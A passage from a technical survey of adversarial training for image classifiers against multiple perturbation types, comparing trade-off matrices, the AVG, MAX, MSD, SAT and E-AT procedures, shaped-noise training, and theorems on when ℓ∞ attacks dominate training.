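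The entries add up to −0.355, or −35.5 percentage points, so the losses outweighed the gains. The matrix is also asymmetric. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, while most semantic training reduced ℓp robustness. Among the norms, ℓ∞ training improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks, but ℓ2 training reduced robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

A larger version with 11 attacks has a sum of −1.578. The table shows its row totals and the average change in accuracy across all 11 attacks, including the one used for training.

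| Trained on | Row total | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor noise | +0.711 | +6.5 |
| ℓ1 | +0.579 | +5.3 |
| ℓ∞ | +0.303 | +2.8 |
| ℓ2 | +0.198 | +1.8 |
| Elastic warping | −0.035 | −0.3 |
| Blur | −0.056 | −0.5 |
| Fog | −0.215 | −2.0 |
| Snow | −0.379 | −3.4 |
| Pixel | −0.504 | −4.6 |
| JPEG | −0.991 | −9.0 |
| Wood | −1.189 | −10.8 |

Factors other than incompatibility also affect these numbers. Each phase seems to have started from the previous phase's weights, so a gain credited to training on one attack may be a recovery from damage done in the phase before. Training on the pixel attack even lowered accuracy against that attack, which a conflict with other sources cannot explain. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that training was still unstable after so few epochs.

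They built the matrix to motivate a bandit method for choosing the next attack, but even choosing at random avoided most of the loss. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with a random attack at each step raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 53.8% on the three norms, and from 35.9% to 49.0% on 18 semantic attacks. Much of the loss in the matrix therefore probably comes from training on one attack at a time and forgetting the others. The average over norms could still have risen even if ℓ∞ accuracy fell.

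### How far the parameters can safely move

Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute this forgetting to parameter drift, the distance that a phase of training moves the model's weights. Let R_p and R_q be the expected worst-case losses under attacks p and q, and let R_avg be their average. Training on p ends at parameters θ_1, and a short phase on q then changes them by Δθ, in the direction that lowers R_q fastest. A second-order expansion gives the change in average loss:

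ΔR_avg ≈ ∇R_avg · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here H is the Hessian of R_avg, the matrix of its second derivatives. If ψ is the angle between the gradients of R_avg and R_q, the first term equals −‖∇R_avg‖ ‖Δθ‖ cos ψ. The second is at most ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. The average loss is therefore sure to fall, within this approximation, if

‖Δθ‖ < 2 ‖∇R_avg‖ cos ψ / λ_max

with ψ below 90° and λ_max positive. Each term affects the safe distance:

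- **Gradient size, ‖∇R_avg‖:** A steep slope leaves room for a larger move. Close to a minimum of the average loss, almost any move can do harm.
- **Alignment, cos ψ:** The safe distance is longest when the direction that helps q also helps the average, and falls to zero when the two are perpendicular.
- **Curvature, λ_max:** High curvature means that the slope can change quickly, so a step that starts downhill may end uphill.

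Suppose the gradient size is 0.5 and λ_max is 10. The safe distance is then 0.1 with perfect alignment and 0.05 at an angle of 60°. With perfect alignment, a move of 0.08 lowers the average loss by at least 0.008, because the upper bound on the change is −0.04 + 0.032 = −0.008. At 60°, the bound for the same move is −0.02 + 0.032 = +0.012, so the loss may rise.

If training on p has reached a minimum of R_p, the gradient of R_p is zero and the gradient of R_avg is half that of R_q. The angle ψ is then zero, but a long phase of training on q can still reduce robustness to p because of the curvature of R_p. Comparing gradients at the start of the phase would not reveal this risk.

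The bound is sufficient but not necessary, since the actual update may avoid the direction of highest curvature. It assumes a small step and smooth losses, but three epochs of fine-tuning can move the weights a long way. It also applies only to the average, so a large gain on q can offset a loss on p. The matrix does not test this explanation directly, because it records accuracies rather than gradients, curvature or drift.

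### Building a trade-off matrix

A more reliable matrix needs independent training runs and a control:

1. Choose several budgets for each source, with comparable strength across sources.
2. Start every run from a fresh copy of the same model, with the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule.
3. Add a control run that continues the model's original training for the same number of updates.
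4. Test every model on the same images, with stronger attacks than in training. Include gradient-free attacks to detect gradient masking. For rotations and translations, search a grid, because Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient-based methods do not reliably find the worst case.
5. Set each entry M_ij to the accuracy under attack j after training on attack i, minus the control's accuracy under attack j.
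6. Repeat the runs with different random seeds and report the spread.

If M_ij and M_ji are both clearly negative, the two sources may truly conflict. If only one is negative, the order of training may matter. Entries near zero suggest that the sources hardly affect each other. At 50% accuracy, each measurement on 1,000 test images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small entries may be noise. The sum of the matrix is a poor summary because it depends on which attacks the developer includes.

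### Telling a true conflict from other causes

The next step is to train one model on both sources and compare it with specialists of the same size. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's specialists reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks, with smaller attack budgets than usual. If the sources didn't conflict, a single model could match both specialists and reach up to 66.2% against the union of the attacks. The joint model described earlier reached 61.1%. A conflict could explain the difference, but so could several other problems.

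The training attacks may be too weak. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's model trained against three norms at once had 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but only 56.0% when they added other ℓ2 attacks, including a gradient-free one. The model had learned to mask its gradients, so its vulnerability came partly from the training attack.

Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. The rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images contained black pixels where the original image no longer filled the frame. A system could use these pixels to send each image to the model trained against that type of attack, which would give an average accuracy of about 77% across ℓ∞ and spatial attacks. A single model trained on both attacks averaged 73.0%.

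To test for a lack of capacity, a developer can train wider networks or give each source its own parameters. Xie and colleagues did the latter on CIFAR-100 by sending images to separate expert modules. Their model reached 13.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 37.4% under a colour attack. The method from *RAMP*, which uses shared parameters, reached 25.5% and 2.9%. Separate parameters gave a better balance, but the model's ℓ∞ accuracy was about 12 points below a specialist's.

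The cause may instead be too little data. Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they had enough capacity to fit it but failed to generalise. Training the joint model and the specialists on increasing amounts of data would show whether the gap between them shrinks.

Perfect training accuracy does not rule out a true conflict. In Tramèr and Boneh's data model, random noise in the weak features keeps the examples in a finite sample far apart, so a large network could memorise them all. Their theorem implies that the network would still do no better than guessing on new data.

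In a true conflict, perturbed inputs from different classes become indistinguishable. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, images x and x′ from different classes can become the same image, one through each attack, if

Σ max(|x_i − x′_i| − ε∞, 0) ≤ ε1

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, this requires the two images' pixel values to differ by less than about 0.036 on average, so the images must be near duplicates. Such a pair proves that no classifier can withstand both attacks on both images, but failing to find one shows only that some classifier can fit the sample. A true conflict becomes more likely if the gap to the specialists persists with larger networks, more data and stronger training attacks, but establishing one requires a proof about the data distribution.

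## Training on several attacks at once

Training one model to withstand several sources of uncertainty requires a way to get a single parameter update from several attacks. Some procedures run every attack and then choose among the results, some choose at every step of the search, and some pick one attack before searching. When a procedure chooses largely determines how much computation it needs. Below, n is the number of sources, and one attack computation is a complete PGD search on a batch.

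### Running every attack: AVG and MAX

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two procedures that run every attack on every batch. AVG trains on all the resulting examples, while MAX keeps only the most damaging one for each image.

```
for each batch (x, y):
    for each source i from 1 to n:
        δ_i ← attack_i(x, y)
        L_i ← loss(f(x + δ_i), y), for each image
    AVG:  L ← mean of L_1 … L_n, for each image
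    MAX:  L ← largest of L_1 … L_n, for each image
    update θ to lower the batch average of L
```

Both need n attack computations per batch. AVG also processes n perturbed copies of each image in the parameter update, where MAX processes one.

MAX minimizes the worst-case loss across attacks, while AVG minimizes the equally weighted average. If an image has losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 2.0 under three attacks, MAX trains only on the third example. The main argument for AVG is that MAX discards the other two examples even when they are almost as damaging, as with losses of 1.9, 1.95 and 2.0.

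Choosing between MAX and AVG made little difference in Tramèr and Boneh's tests. MAX had higher union accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but they tested on only 1,000 images. AVG had higher average accuracy, which it is designed to maximize, in only one of the four.

### Choosing a direction at every step: MSD

AVG and MAX search each perturbation set separately, although the attacker can use any point in the union. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), a single search that considers all the norms at every step.

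```
δ ← 0
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
    for each norm i from 1 to n:
        δ_i ← Π_i(δ + step_i(g))
    δ ← whichever δ_i gives the highest loss
update θ on (x + δ, y)
```

Each norm uses a different attack step. The ℓ∞ step changes every entry by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the entry with the largest gradient. Changing one entry at a time is slow, so Maini and colleagues spread the ℓ1 step over a random number of entries, between 5 and 20. They found that this randomness also reduced gradient masking.

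MSD computes only one attack per batch, but that attack takes more compute. The norms share a gradient, but each candidate needs its own forward pass.

A small example shows how the path can differ from that of MAX. Take an input with two entries, an ℓ1 budget of 1.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, and let a perturbation (u, v) raise the loss by

u + 0.8v + 1.2v²

Every search starts at zero, where the gradient is (1, 0.8). The ℓ1 step has length 1, and the ℓ∞ step changes each entry by 0.5.

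Under MAX, the ℓ1 search changes only u, which has the larger gradient. It moves to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0), where the increase in loss is 1.5. The gradient for v stays at 0.8 throughout, so the search never switches. The ℓ∞ search moves to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (1, 1), for an increase of 3.0, and MAX trains on that point. MSD takes a different route:

| Step | Start | ℓ1 candidate | Increase in loss | ℓ∞ candidate | Increase in loss | Kept |
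|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 | ℓ∞ |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 1.25) | 3.125 | (1, 1) | 3.0 | ℓ1 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.25) | (0, 1.5) | 3.9 | (0.75, 1) | 2.75 | ℓ1 |

After the first step the gradient is (1, 2), so the ℓ1 step now changes v. It leads to (0.5, 1.5), which exceeds the ℓ1 budget by 0.5, so the projection subtracts 0.25 from each entry. The third step reaches (0, 1.5), the most damaging point in the union. An ℓ∞ step led MSD to a corner of the ℓ1 ball that the separate ℓ1 search missed.

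MSD's advantage is not guaranteed. If the ℓ1 search started at random with v above about 0.08, it would find the same corner on its own. MSD's result also depends on its step sizes. With an ℓ1 step of 0.5 instead of 1, it stops at (1, 1), as MAX does. Maini and colleagues used this sensitivity by adjusting the relative step sizes when training favoured one norm. The same adjustment did not help AVG or MAX.

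### The original MSD results

Maini and colleagues compared the three procedures on MNIST with a four-layer convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The budgets for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 test images under a mixture of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

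| Data | Method | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AVG | 99.1 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| MNIST | MAX | 98.6 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD performed best on both datasets, while AVG and MAX ranked in a different order on each. On MNIST, much of the difference came from gradient masking. The AVG model kept 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but only 45.4% under a gradient-free attack.

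AVG and MAX were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the MAX settings that Maini and colleagues tried on MNIST gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD settings gave a union accuracy above 50%. To get good results from AVG and MAX on CIFAR-10, they had to train with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 they used in testing.

Part of MSD's lead therefore depended on how well the competing methods were tuned. Maini and colleagues compared MSD with Tramèr and Boneh's published CIFAR-10 results, using the smaller ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets from that work. In that comparison, MSD led MAX by about two percentage points (63.2% against 61.1%).

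### One random attack per batch: SAT

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, conjectured that training has to cover every attack but need not run them all at every update. Their stochastic adversarial training (SAT) draws one attack at random for each batch:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    draw i uniformly from 1 … n
    δ ← attack_i(x, y)
    update θ on (x + δ, y)
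```

SAT computes one attack per batch, however many sources there are. It chooses each of the n attacks with probability 1/n, so its expected gradient is the mean of the n separate gradients. AVG computes this mean directly, so SAT follows the same direction on average, but with more noise.

Madaan and colleagues added two components to SAT. The first is a consistency loss, which penalises the model for giving different predictions on three versions of an image: the original, the attacked version and one with added noise. If p_1, p_2 and p_3 are the predicted class probabilities and M is their mean, the loss is

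⅓ · [ KL(p_1 ‖ M) + KL(p_2 ‖ M) + KL(p_3 ‖ M) ]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero when all three predictions agree.

The second component is a small network that generates the noise. For each batch, training goes through four stages:

1. The generator takes the images and some random numbers and produces noisy images, which a projection keeps within the perturbation set of the attack drawn for that batch.
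2. A temporary copy of the classifier takes one training step on the noisy images.
3. The generator's parameters change to lower the copy's loss on the attacked images. The generator thus learns to produce noise that makes a classifier more robust when it trains on that noise.
4. The real classifier takes a training step on the attacked images, with the consistency loss added.

On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, SAT alone reached 35.0% union accuracy in 5.5 hours. Adding the consistency loss with ordinary random noise raised this to 40.6%. Using the learned generator instead of random noise raised it to 41.4% and took 8.4 hours, so most of the gain came from the consistency loss. The generator contributed more on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where the three accuracies were 26.2%, 31.1% and 34.2%.

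The full method took about half as long as the procedures that use every norm on every batch. MSD still did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with 42.7% in 16.7 hours. The additions also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about five points.

### Training on the two extreme norms: E-AT

Another way to save computation is to leave out a source that the others already cover. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and relied on these to provide ℓ2 robustness too, a method they called extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT).

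The argument builds on the affine set. A linear classifier that withstands attacks from both balls also withstands attacks from this set. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the set contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, so such a classifier needs no ℓ2 training.

A network with ReLU activations is only piecewise linear, and a perturbation may cross from one piece to another, so Croce and Hein treated the result as a rule of thumb for these networks and tested it. They fine-tuned models with different pairs of budgets, keeping ε1 · ε∞ constant. The ℓ2 ball inside the affine set therefore stayed almost the same size, while the size of the ball inside the union varied more than threefold. The models' ℓ2 robustness hardly changed, as the argument predicts.

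The rule depends on the budgets. If the target ℓ2 budget were 1 instead of 0.5, the affine set would no longer contain the ℓ2 ball, and a developer would have reason to train on ℓ2 as well.

E-AT draws one of the two attacks for each batch, and draws the one with the higher current error more often:

```
at the start of each epoch: reset the running errors e_1 and e_∞
for each batch (x, y):
    choose ℓ1 with probability e_1 / (e_1 + e_∞), otherwise ℓ∞
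    δ ← chosen attack on (x, y)
    add the batch's error under this attack to that norm's running average
    update θ on (x + δ, y)
```

Training already runs the attacks used to measure these errors, so the method still needs only one attack computation per batch. If fine-tuning starts from an ℓ∞-trained model with errors of 92% under ℓ1 and 52% under ℓ∞, the probability of choosing ℓ1 is 92/144, or 64%. Once the errors are 51% and 56%, the probability is 48%. This weighting is for short fine-tuning, where the model starts with very uneven robustness. For training from scratch, Croce and Hein found that alternating between the attacks or sampling them equally already worked well.

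E-AT takes little compute, so it was practical for large networks that others had already trained against ℓ∞. Three epochs raised the union accuracy of one very large CIFAR-10 model from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from zero to 21.7%, at budgets of 255 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞.

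### How the procedures compare

Croce and Hein also ran all five procedures on CIFAR-10 with the same 18-layer network. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained model for three epochs and separately trained models from scratch. The times are for one epoch of fine-tuning, and the first row shows ordinary ℓ∞ training.

| Method | Attack computations per batch | Seconds per epoch | Union accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Union accuracy, from scratch (%) |
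|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 1 | 151 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| AVG | 3 | 479 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 3 | 466 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 1, with three candidates per step | 306 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| SAT | 1 | 161 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| E-AT | 1 | 160 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

All five are far better than training on ℓ∞ alone, and they differ little from one another. MSD's 12-point lead over MAX in the original CIFAR-10 results has disappeared. Madaan and colleagues found MSD ahead of MAX by three points on CIFAR-10 and five on SVHN, but slightly behind on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. MSD's more reliable advantage is that it does about as well as MAX in two thirds of the time. Both can still end up training mostly on a single source.

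AVG is the hardest to justify because it takes three times as much computation as SAT and has almost the same union accuracy. The similar accuracy is expected, since the two procedures have the same average gradient.

Training on several norms also gave some protection against other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested wider networks against eight attacks that none of the networks had been trained on, including adversarial patches, fog and elastic warping. The E-AT model classified 15.9% of images correctly under all eight attacks, compared with 15.3% for the MAX model and 8.6% for the best single-norm model.

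In 2026, Wang, Wei and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 attacks, fine-tuning the same kind of 18-layer network for ten epochs. Their version of E-AT favours the attacks against which the network's robust accuracy is currently lowest. They also tried cycling through the attacks in a fixed order. The table gives weighted average accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for the norm-bounded attacks and the 18 semantic ones.

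| Data | AVG | SAT | E-AT | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| SVHN | 56.3 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 53.0 |
| Average training time (seconds) | 47,241 | 2,387 | 2,391 | 2,375 |

AVG, SAT and E-AT are within half a point of one another on every dataset, and most of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Random sampling clearly outperforms a fixed order only on SVHN, where the model may have overfit to the fixed order.

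Methods with equal averages can still differ on individual types of attack. On CIFAR-10, E-AT scored about a point lower than SAT on the three norms and a point higher on the semantic attacks. The averages also depend on how the attacks are weighted. On the two CIFAR datasets, each norm counted six times as much as each semantic attack, while on SVHN the extra weight went to snow, fog and blur. Wang, Wei and colleagues did not report union accuracy in this comparison or include MAX and MSD, so it provides little evidence about the worst case. The results don't show that running every attack on every batch improves average robustness to many attacks enough to justify the extra computation.

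### Adding shaped noise to ℓ∞ training

Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks and added random noise to the images. Their method, shaped noise augmented processing (SNAP), can be added to any existing ℓ∞ training procedure.

The noise has a fixed total power P, which the method divides unevenly among the d input values. Every ten epochs, it runs ℓ2 attacks on a fifth of the training images and measures r_j, the root mean square of the perturbation at input value j. The noise variance at that value then becomes

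σ_j² = P · r_j / (r_1 + … + r_d)

If an image had only two values, with r_1 = 0.03 and r_2 = 0.01, the first would receive three quarters of the noise power. The noise is therefore strongest where attacks usually change the image most. The ℓ2 attacks only shape the noise, and the extra computation is about 10%.

Adversarial training makes the boundary between classes less curved. Patil and colleagues argued that the most damaging ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations then point in more similar directions. In an ordinarily trained network, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations were spread over almost all of about 3,000 directions, but in an ℓ∞-trained network, all three kinds were concentrated in about 250. They used this to explain how noise around an ℓ∞ perturbation can help to cover the other two kinds.

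The type of noise also matters. Adding uniform noise to ordinary ℓ∞ PGD training raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 15.0% to 26.6%, while Gaussian noise raised it to 31.9% and Laplace noise to 35.6%. Laplace noise produces more extreme values at the same variance, so it more closely resembles an ℓ1 attack that changes a few pixels a lot.

Patil and colleagues compared training times on one graphics processor and also varied the number of attack steps in AVG and MSD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images with robustness to attacks. All the runs below lasted 50 epochs.

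| Method | Union accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| MSD, 50 steps | 47.0 | 1,693 |
| MSD, 30 steps | 44.9 | 978 |
| MSD, 10 steps | 33.3 | 342 |
| MSD, 5 steps | 12.6 | 185 |
| AVG, 20 steps | 40.4 | 1,834 |
| AVG, 10 steps | 38.9 | 956 |
| AVG, 2 steps | 22.0 | 232 |
| TRADES with ℓ∞ | 21.4 | 258 |
| TRADES with ℓ∞ and shaped noise | 40.8 | 280 |

MSD is the best choice in this table when there is plenty of time for training. When training has to finish in about five hours, shaped noise gives much better results than shortened versions of MSD or AVG. The collapse of MSD at five steps may come from its step size. At the 0.003 that Maini and colleagues used for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, five steps cover only half of the perturbation budget.

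The noise also made training on ImageNet practical. It raised the union accuracy of a 50-layer network from 12.6% to 32.4%, with about 5% more training time, at budgets of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 72 for ℓ1. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets are smaller than Croce and Hein's, so the result is not comparable with the 21.7% from E-AT.

The method does not remove the trade-off between norms. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.8% to 44.8%. The final prediction averages over noise samples, so classifying an image takes several forward passes. In testing, Patil and colleagues accounted for this randomness by averaging the network's outputs over eight noise samples before computing each attack gradient.

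### Training on composed attacks

The procedures so far prepare a model for an attacker who uses one source on each image. To train against the affine and full-strength combinations described earlier, the developer has to include them in the inner maximisation. Tramèr and Boneh used combined attacks only for testing, but their searches show how to build them. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise, they alternated between updating the two perturbations. For rotations and noise, they drew random rotations and translations of up to a fraction β of the full size, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each with a fraction 1 − β of the full noise budget, and kept the worst result. Each draw requires a full attack computation, so training with ten draws per image would take about as much computation as AVG with ten sources.

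Hsiung and colleagues extended adversarial training to their sequences of full-strength transformations. A basic version of such training is:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    choose an order for the n transformations
    x′ ← x
    for each transformation T_k in that order:
        search for the strength δ_k that most raises the loss on T_k(x′; δ_k)
        x′ ← T_k(x′; δ_k)
    update θ on (x′, y)
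```

With K gradient steps for each strength, this takes about n attack computations per batch, roughly the same as MAX. The searches must run one after another because each starts from the output of the last. Improving the order as well takes further steps.

If every transformation can have zero strength, the composed set contains all the single attacks. With a perfect search, training on compositions would then be at least as demanding as training on the union of the single attacks. Real searches will mostly return strong combinations, so training may include few examples of any source acting alone, and a developer should still test each source separately. There is less reason to train on compositions when combining the sources adds little, as with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise on CIFAR-10.

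### One source with a range of budgets

A similar problem arises with a single norm when the attacker's budget is unknown. Each budget can count as a separate source, but because the balls are nested, an exact MAX procedure would always choose the largest budget. If that is 8/255, MAX is the same as ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, which reduces accuracy on unaltered images and under weak attacks.

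The alternative is to train for an average over budgets. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* states the goal as

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D E_ε∼P [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ, ε), y) ]

where P is a distribution over budgets. Drawing ε at random for training is the counterpart of SAT, with budgets in place of norms.

The model f_θ takes ε as a second input. A small network converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features, so one set of weights can behave differently at different budgets. This increases the parameter count by 4.6%. During training, P gives extra weight to ε = 0, which helps preserve accuracy on unaltered images.

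The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network under 20-step PGD. The column headings are attack budgets in units of 1/255.

| Training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 69.8 |
| Random budget, ordinary network | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 | 71.2 |
| A separate model for each budget | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 74.0 |
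| Conditional network, input matches the attack | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |
| Conditional network, input fixed at 8 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 73.1 |

Training an ordinary network with random budgets improves its accuracy under weak attacks but lowers it by about four points at the largest budget. The conditional network avoids most of this tradeoff and slightly exceeds the average accuracy of five separate models.

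It needs the attacker's budget as an input to get its best results, and a defender rarely knows that budget. With the input fixed at 0, accuracy under the largest attack falls to 11.7%. Fixing it at 8 is safer and still gives a higher mean accuracy than the ordinary networks, but accuracy on unaltered images drops by more than six points.

The method also worked less well on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a wider network and a budget of 8/255, the conditional model reached 21.8% accuracy even with the correct input, while a model trained for that budget alone reached 39.6%.

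## How one source comes to dominate, and how to detect it

MAX and MSD train on one perturbation per image. If nearly all of these perturbations come from the same source, that source dominates training, and the other sources add computation but have little effect on the model. AVG uses every source at every update, but one source can still determine the direction of the update if its gradients are much larger than the others'.

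### Training as a bargaining game

Wang, Zhang and colleagues described training on several attacks as a bargaining game in which each attack is a player. Player k proposes a perturbation δ_k, and the players must agree on one update to the parameters:

θ ← θ − η · Σ γ_k · ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ_k), y)

The agreement weights γ_k are non-negative and sum to 1. With three attacks, AVG gives each a weight of 1/3, while MAX and MSD give one attack a weight of 1 and the others 0. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the outcome when negotiations fail. Here it is any update that gives one player all the weight.

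A source dominates if its weight is 1 at every update. Few training runs meet this definition, because MAX chooses the most damaging source separately for each image. If ℓ∞ does the most damage to 90 of the 100 images in a batch, its weight over the batch is 0.9. The share of images on which a source does the most damage therefore measures how close it comes to dominating.

### Which attack is worst for a linear classifier

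A linear classifier with weights w has a margin of y(w · x) on an input x with label y, which is +1 or −1. A negative margin is an error. The strongest attack of each type lowers the margin by its budget times the dual norm of w:

| Attack | Strongest perturbation | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Changes every entry by ε∞, against the sign of its weight | ε∞ · ‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | Moves the input straight towards the decision boundary | ε2 · ‖w‖₂ |
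| ℓ1 | Spends the whole budget on the entry with the largest weight | ε1 · ‖w‖∞ |

Suppose w has length 1 and gives equal weight to m of the inputs and none to the rest. Each non-zero weight is then 1/√m, and the three losses of margin are ε∞√m, ε2 and ε1/√m. The table gives their values for budgets of ε∞ = 0.03, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12.

| Inputs with non-zero weight | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
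| 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3,072 | 1.66 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

If the classifier uses all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the ℓ∞ attack does by far the most damage, even though its budget is numerically the smallest. If only one weight is non-zero, the ℓ1 attack does the most. The two attacks do equal damage when the classifier uses 400 values equally, because 400 is the ratio of the ℓ1 budget to the ℓ∞ budget.

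ℓ2 is never the worst attack at these budgets, whatever the weights. For any w, ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, so the larger of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 losses is at least √(0.03 × 12) · ‖w‖₂ = 0.6 · ‖w‖₂. MAX would therefore never train a linear classifier on ℓ2, which fits Croce and Hein's decision to leave that norm out.

These losses of margin do not depend on x, so the same attack is worst for every input and completely dominates the others. In a neural network, the gradient of the margin with respect to the input replaces w for small perturbations. This gradient varies between images, so the worst attack can vary too.

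Training against a dominant source can also end its dominance by making the model more vulnerable to another source. For example, training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises ‖w‖₁, which favours a few large weights, and ℓ1 attacks exploit these weights. If the weights change gradually, MAX should switch to ℓ1 once the two attacks cause equal loss.

### Four theorems about domination

Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that ℓ∞ can dominate in a data model close to Tramèr and Boneh's. In this model, the strong feature matches the label y with probability p, and each of the d weak features has mean μy. They train a linear classifier, whose weight vector has length 1, on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Training starts from a classifier fitted to unaltered data, then alternates between computing the exact perturbations for the current weights and finding the exact best weights for those fixed perturbations.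 MAX and MSD are identical here because each attack has a closed-form solution.

Theorem 1 requires all of the following:

- μ ≥ 4/√d
- ε∞ ≥ 2μ
- p ≤ 0.977
- ε∞ ≥ (2/d) · ε1
- ε∞ ≥ √(2/d) · ε2

Under these conditions, the ℓ∞ loss is at least as large as the other two for every example at every step, so ℓ∞ dominates. The limit on p stops the classifier from relying mainly on the strong feature. Each weak feature then keeps a weight of magnitude at least 1/√(2d), so ‖w‖₁ is at least √(d/2) and the ℓ∞ attack increases the loss substantially.

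For d = 2,500, the smallest values that the theorem allows are μ = 0.08 and ε∞ = 0.16. ℓ∞ then dominates for any ℓ2 budget up to 5.7 and any ℓ1 budget up to 200. The ℓ1 limit is too high because the proof assumes a weak ℓ1 attack that spreads its budget over all entries in proportion to their weights. For weights of (0.8, 0.6), this attack lowers the margin by 0.71 · ε1, while the strongest one lowers it by 0.8 · ε1. The difference is much larger when one weight is far larger than thousands of others. Against the strongest ℓ1 attack, the same proof would guarantee domination only for ℓ1 budgets up to about 8.

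Wang, Zhang and colleagues also wrote that ℓ∞ dominates in high dimensions even though its ball lies inside the ℓ1 ball. The containment holds only for the two-dimensional slices they illustrate. In the example above, a corner of the full ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ1 norm of about 400, twice the largest ℓ1 budget that the theorem allows. If the full ℓ∞ ball did lie inside the ℓ1 ball, an ℓ1 attacker could copy every ℓ∞ attack and do at least as much damage.

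Theorem 3 concerns convergence. If ℓ∞ dominates and ε∞ is larger than μ, the weights of the weak features change sign at every round, so training never settles. Its proof also needs an upper limit on p. With μ = 0.08 and ε∞ = 0.16, the rounds go as follows:

1. The weak features have mean 0.08 for label +1, so their weights are positive.
2. The attack subtracts 0.16, which moves the mean to −0.08. The best new weights are negative.
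3. The attack now adds 0.16, which moves the mean to 0.24. The best new weights are positive again.

Changing the signs does not change any norm of w, so ℓ∞ stays the worst attack and the cycle continues.

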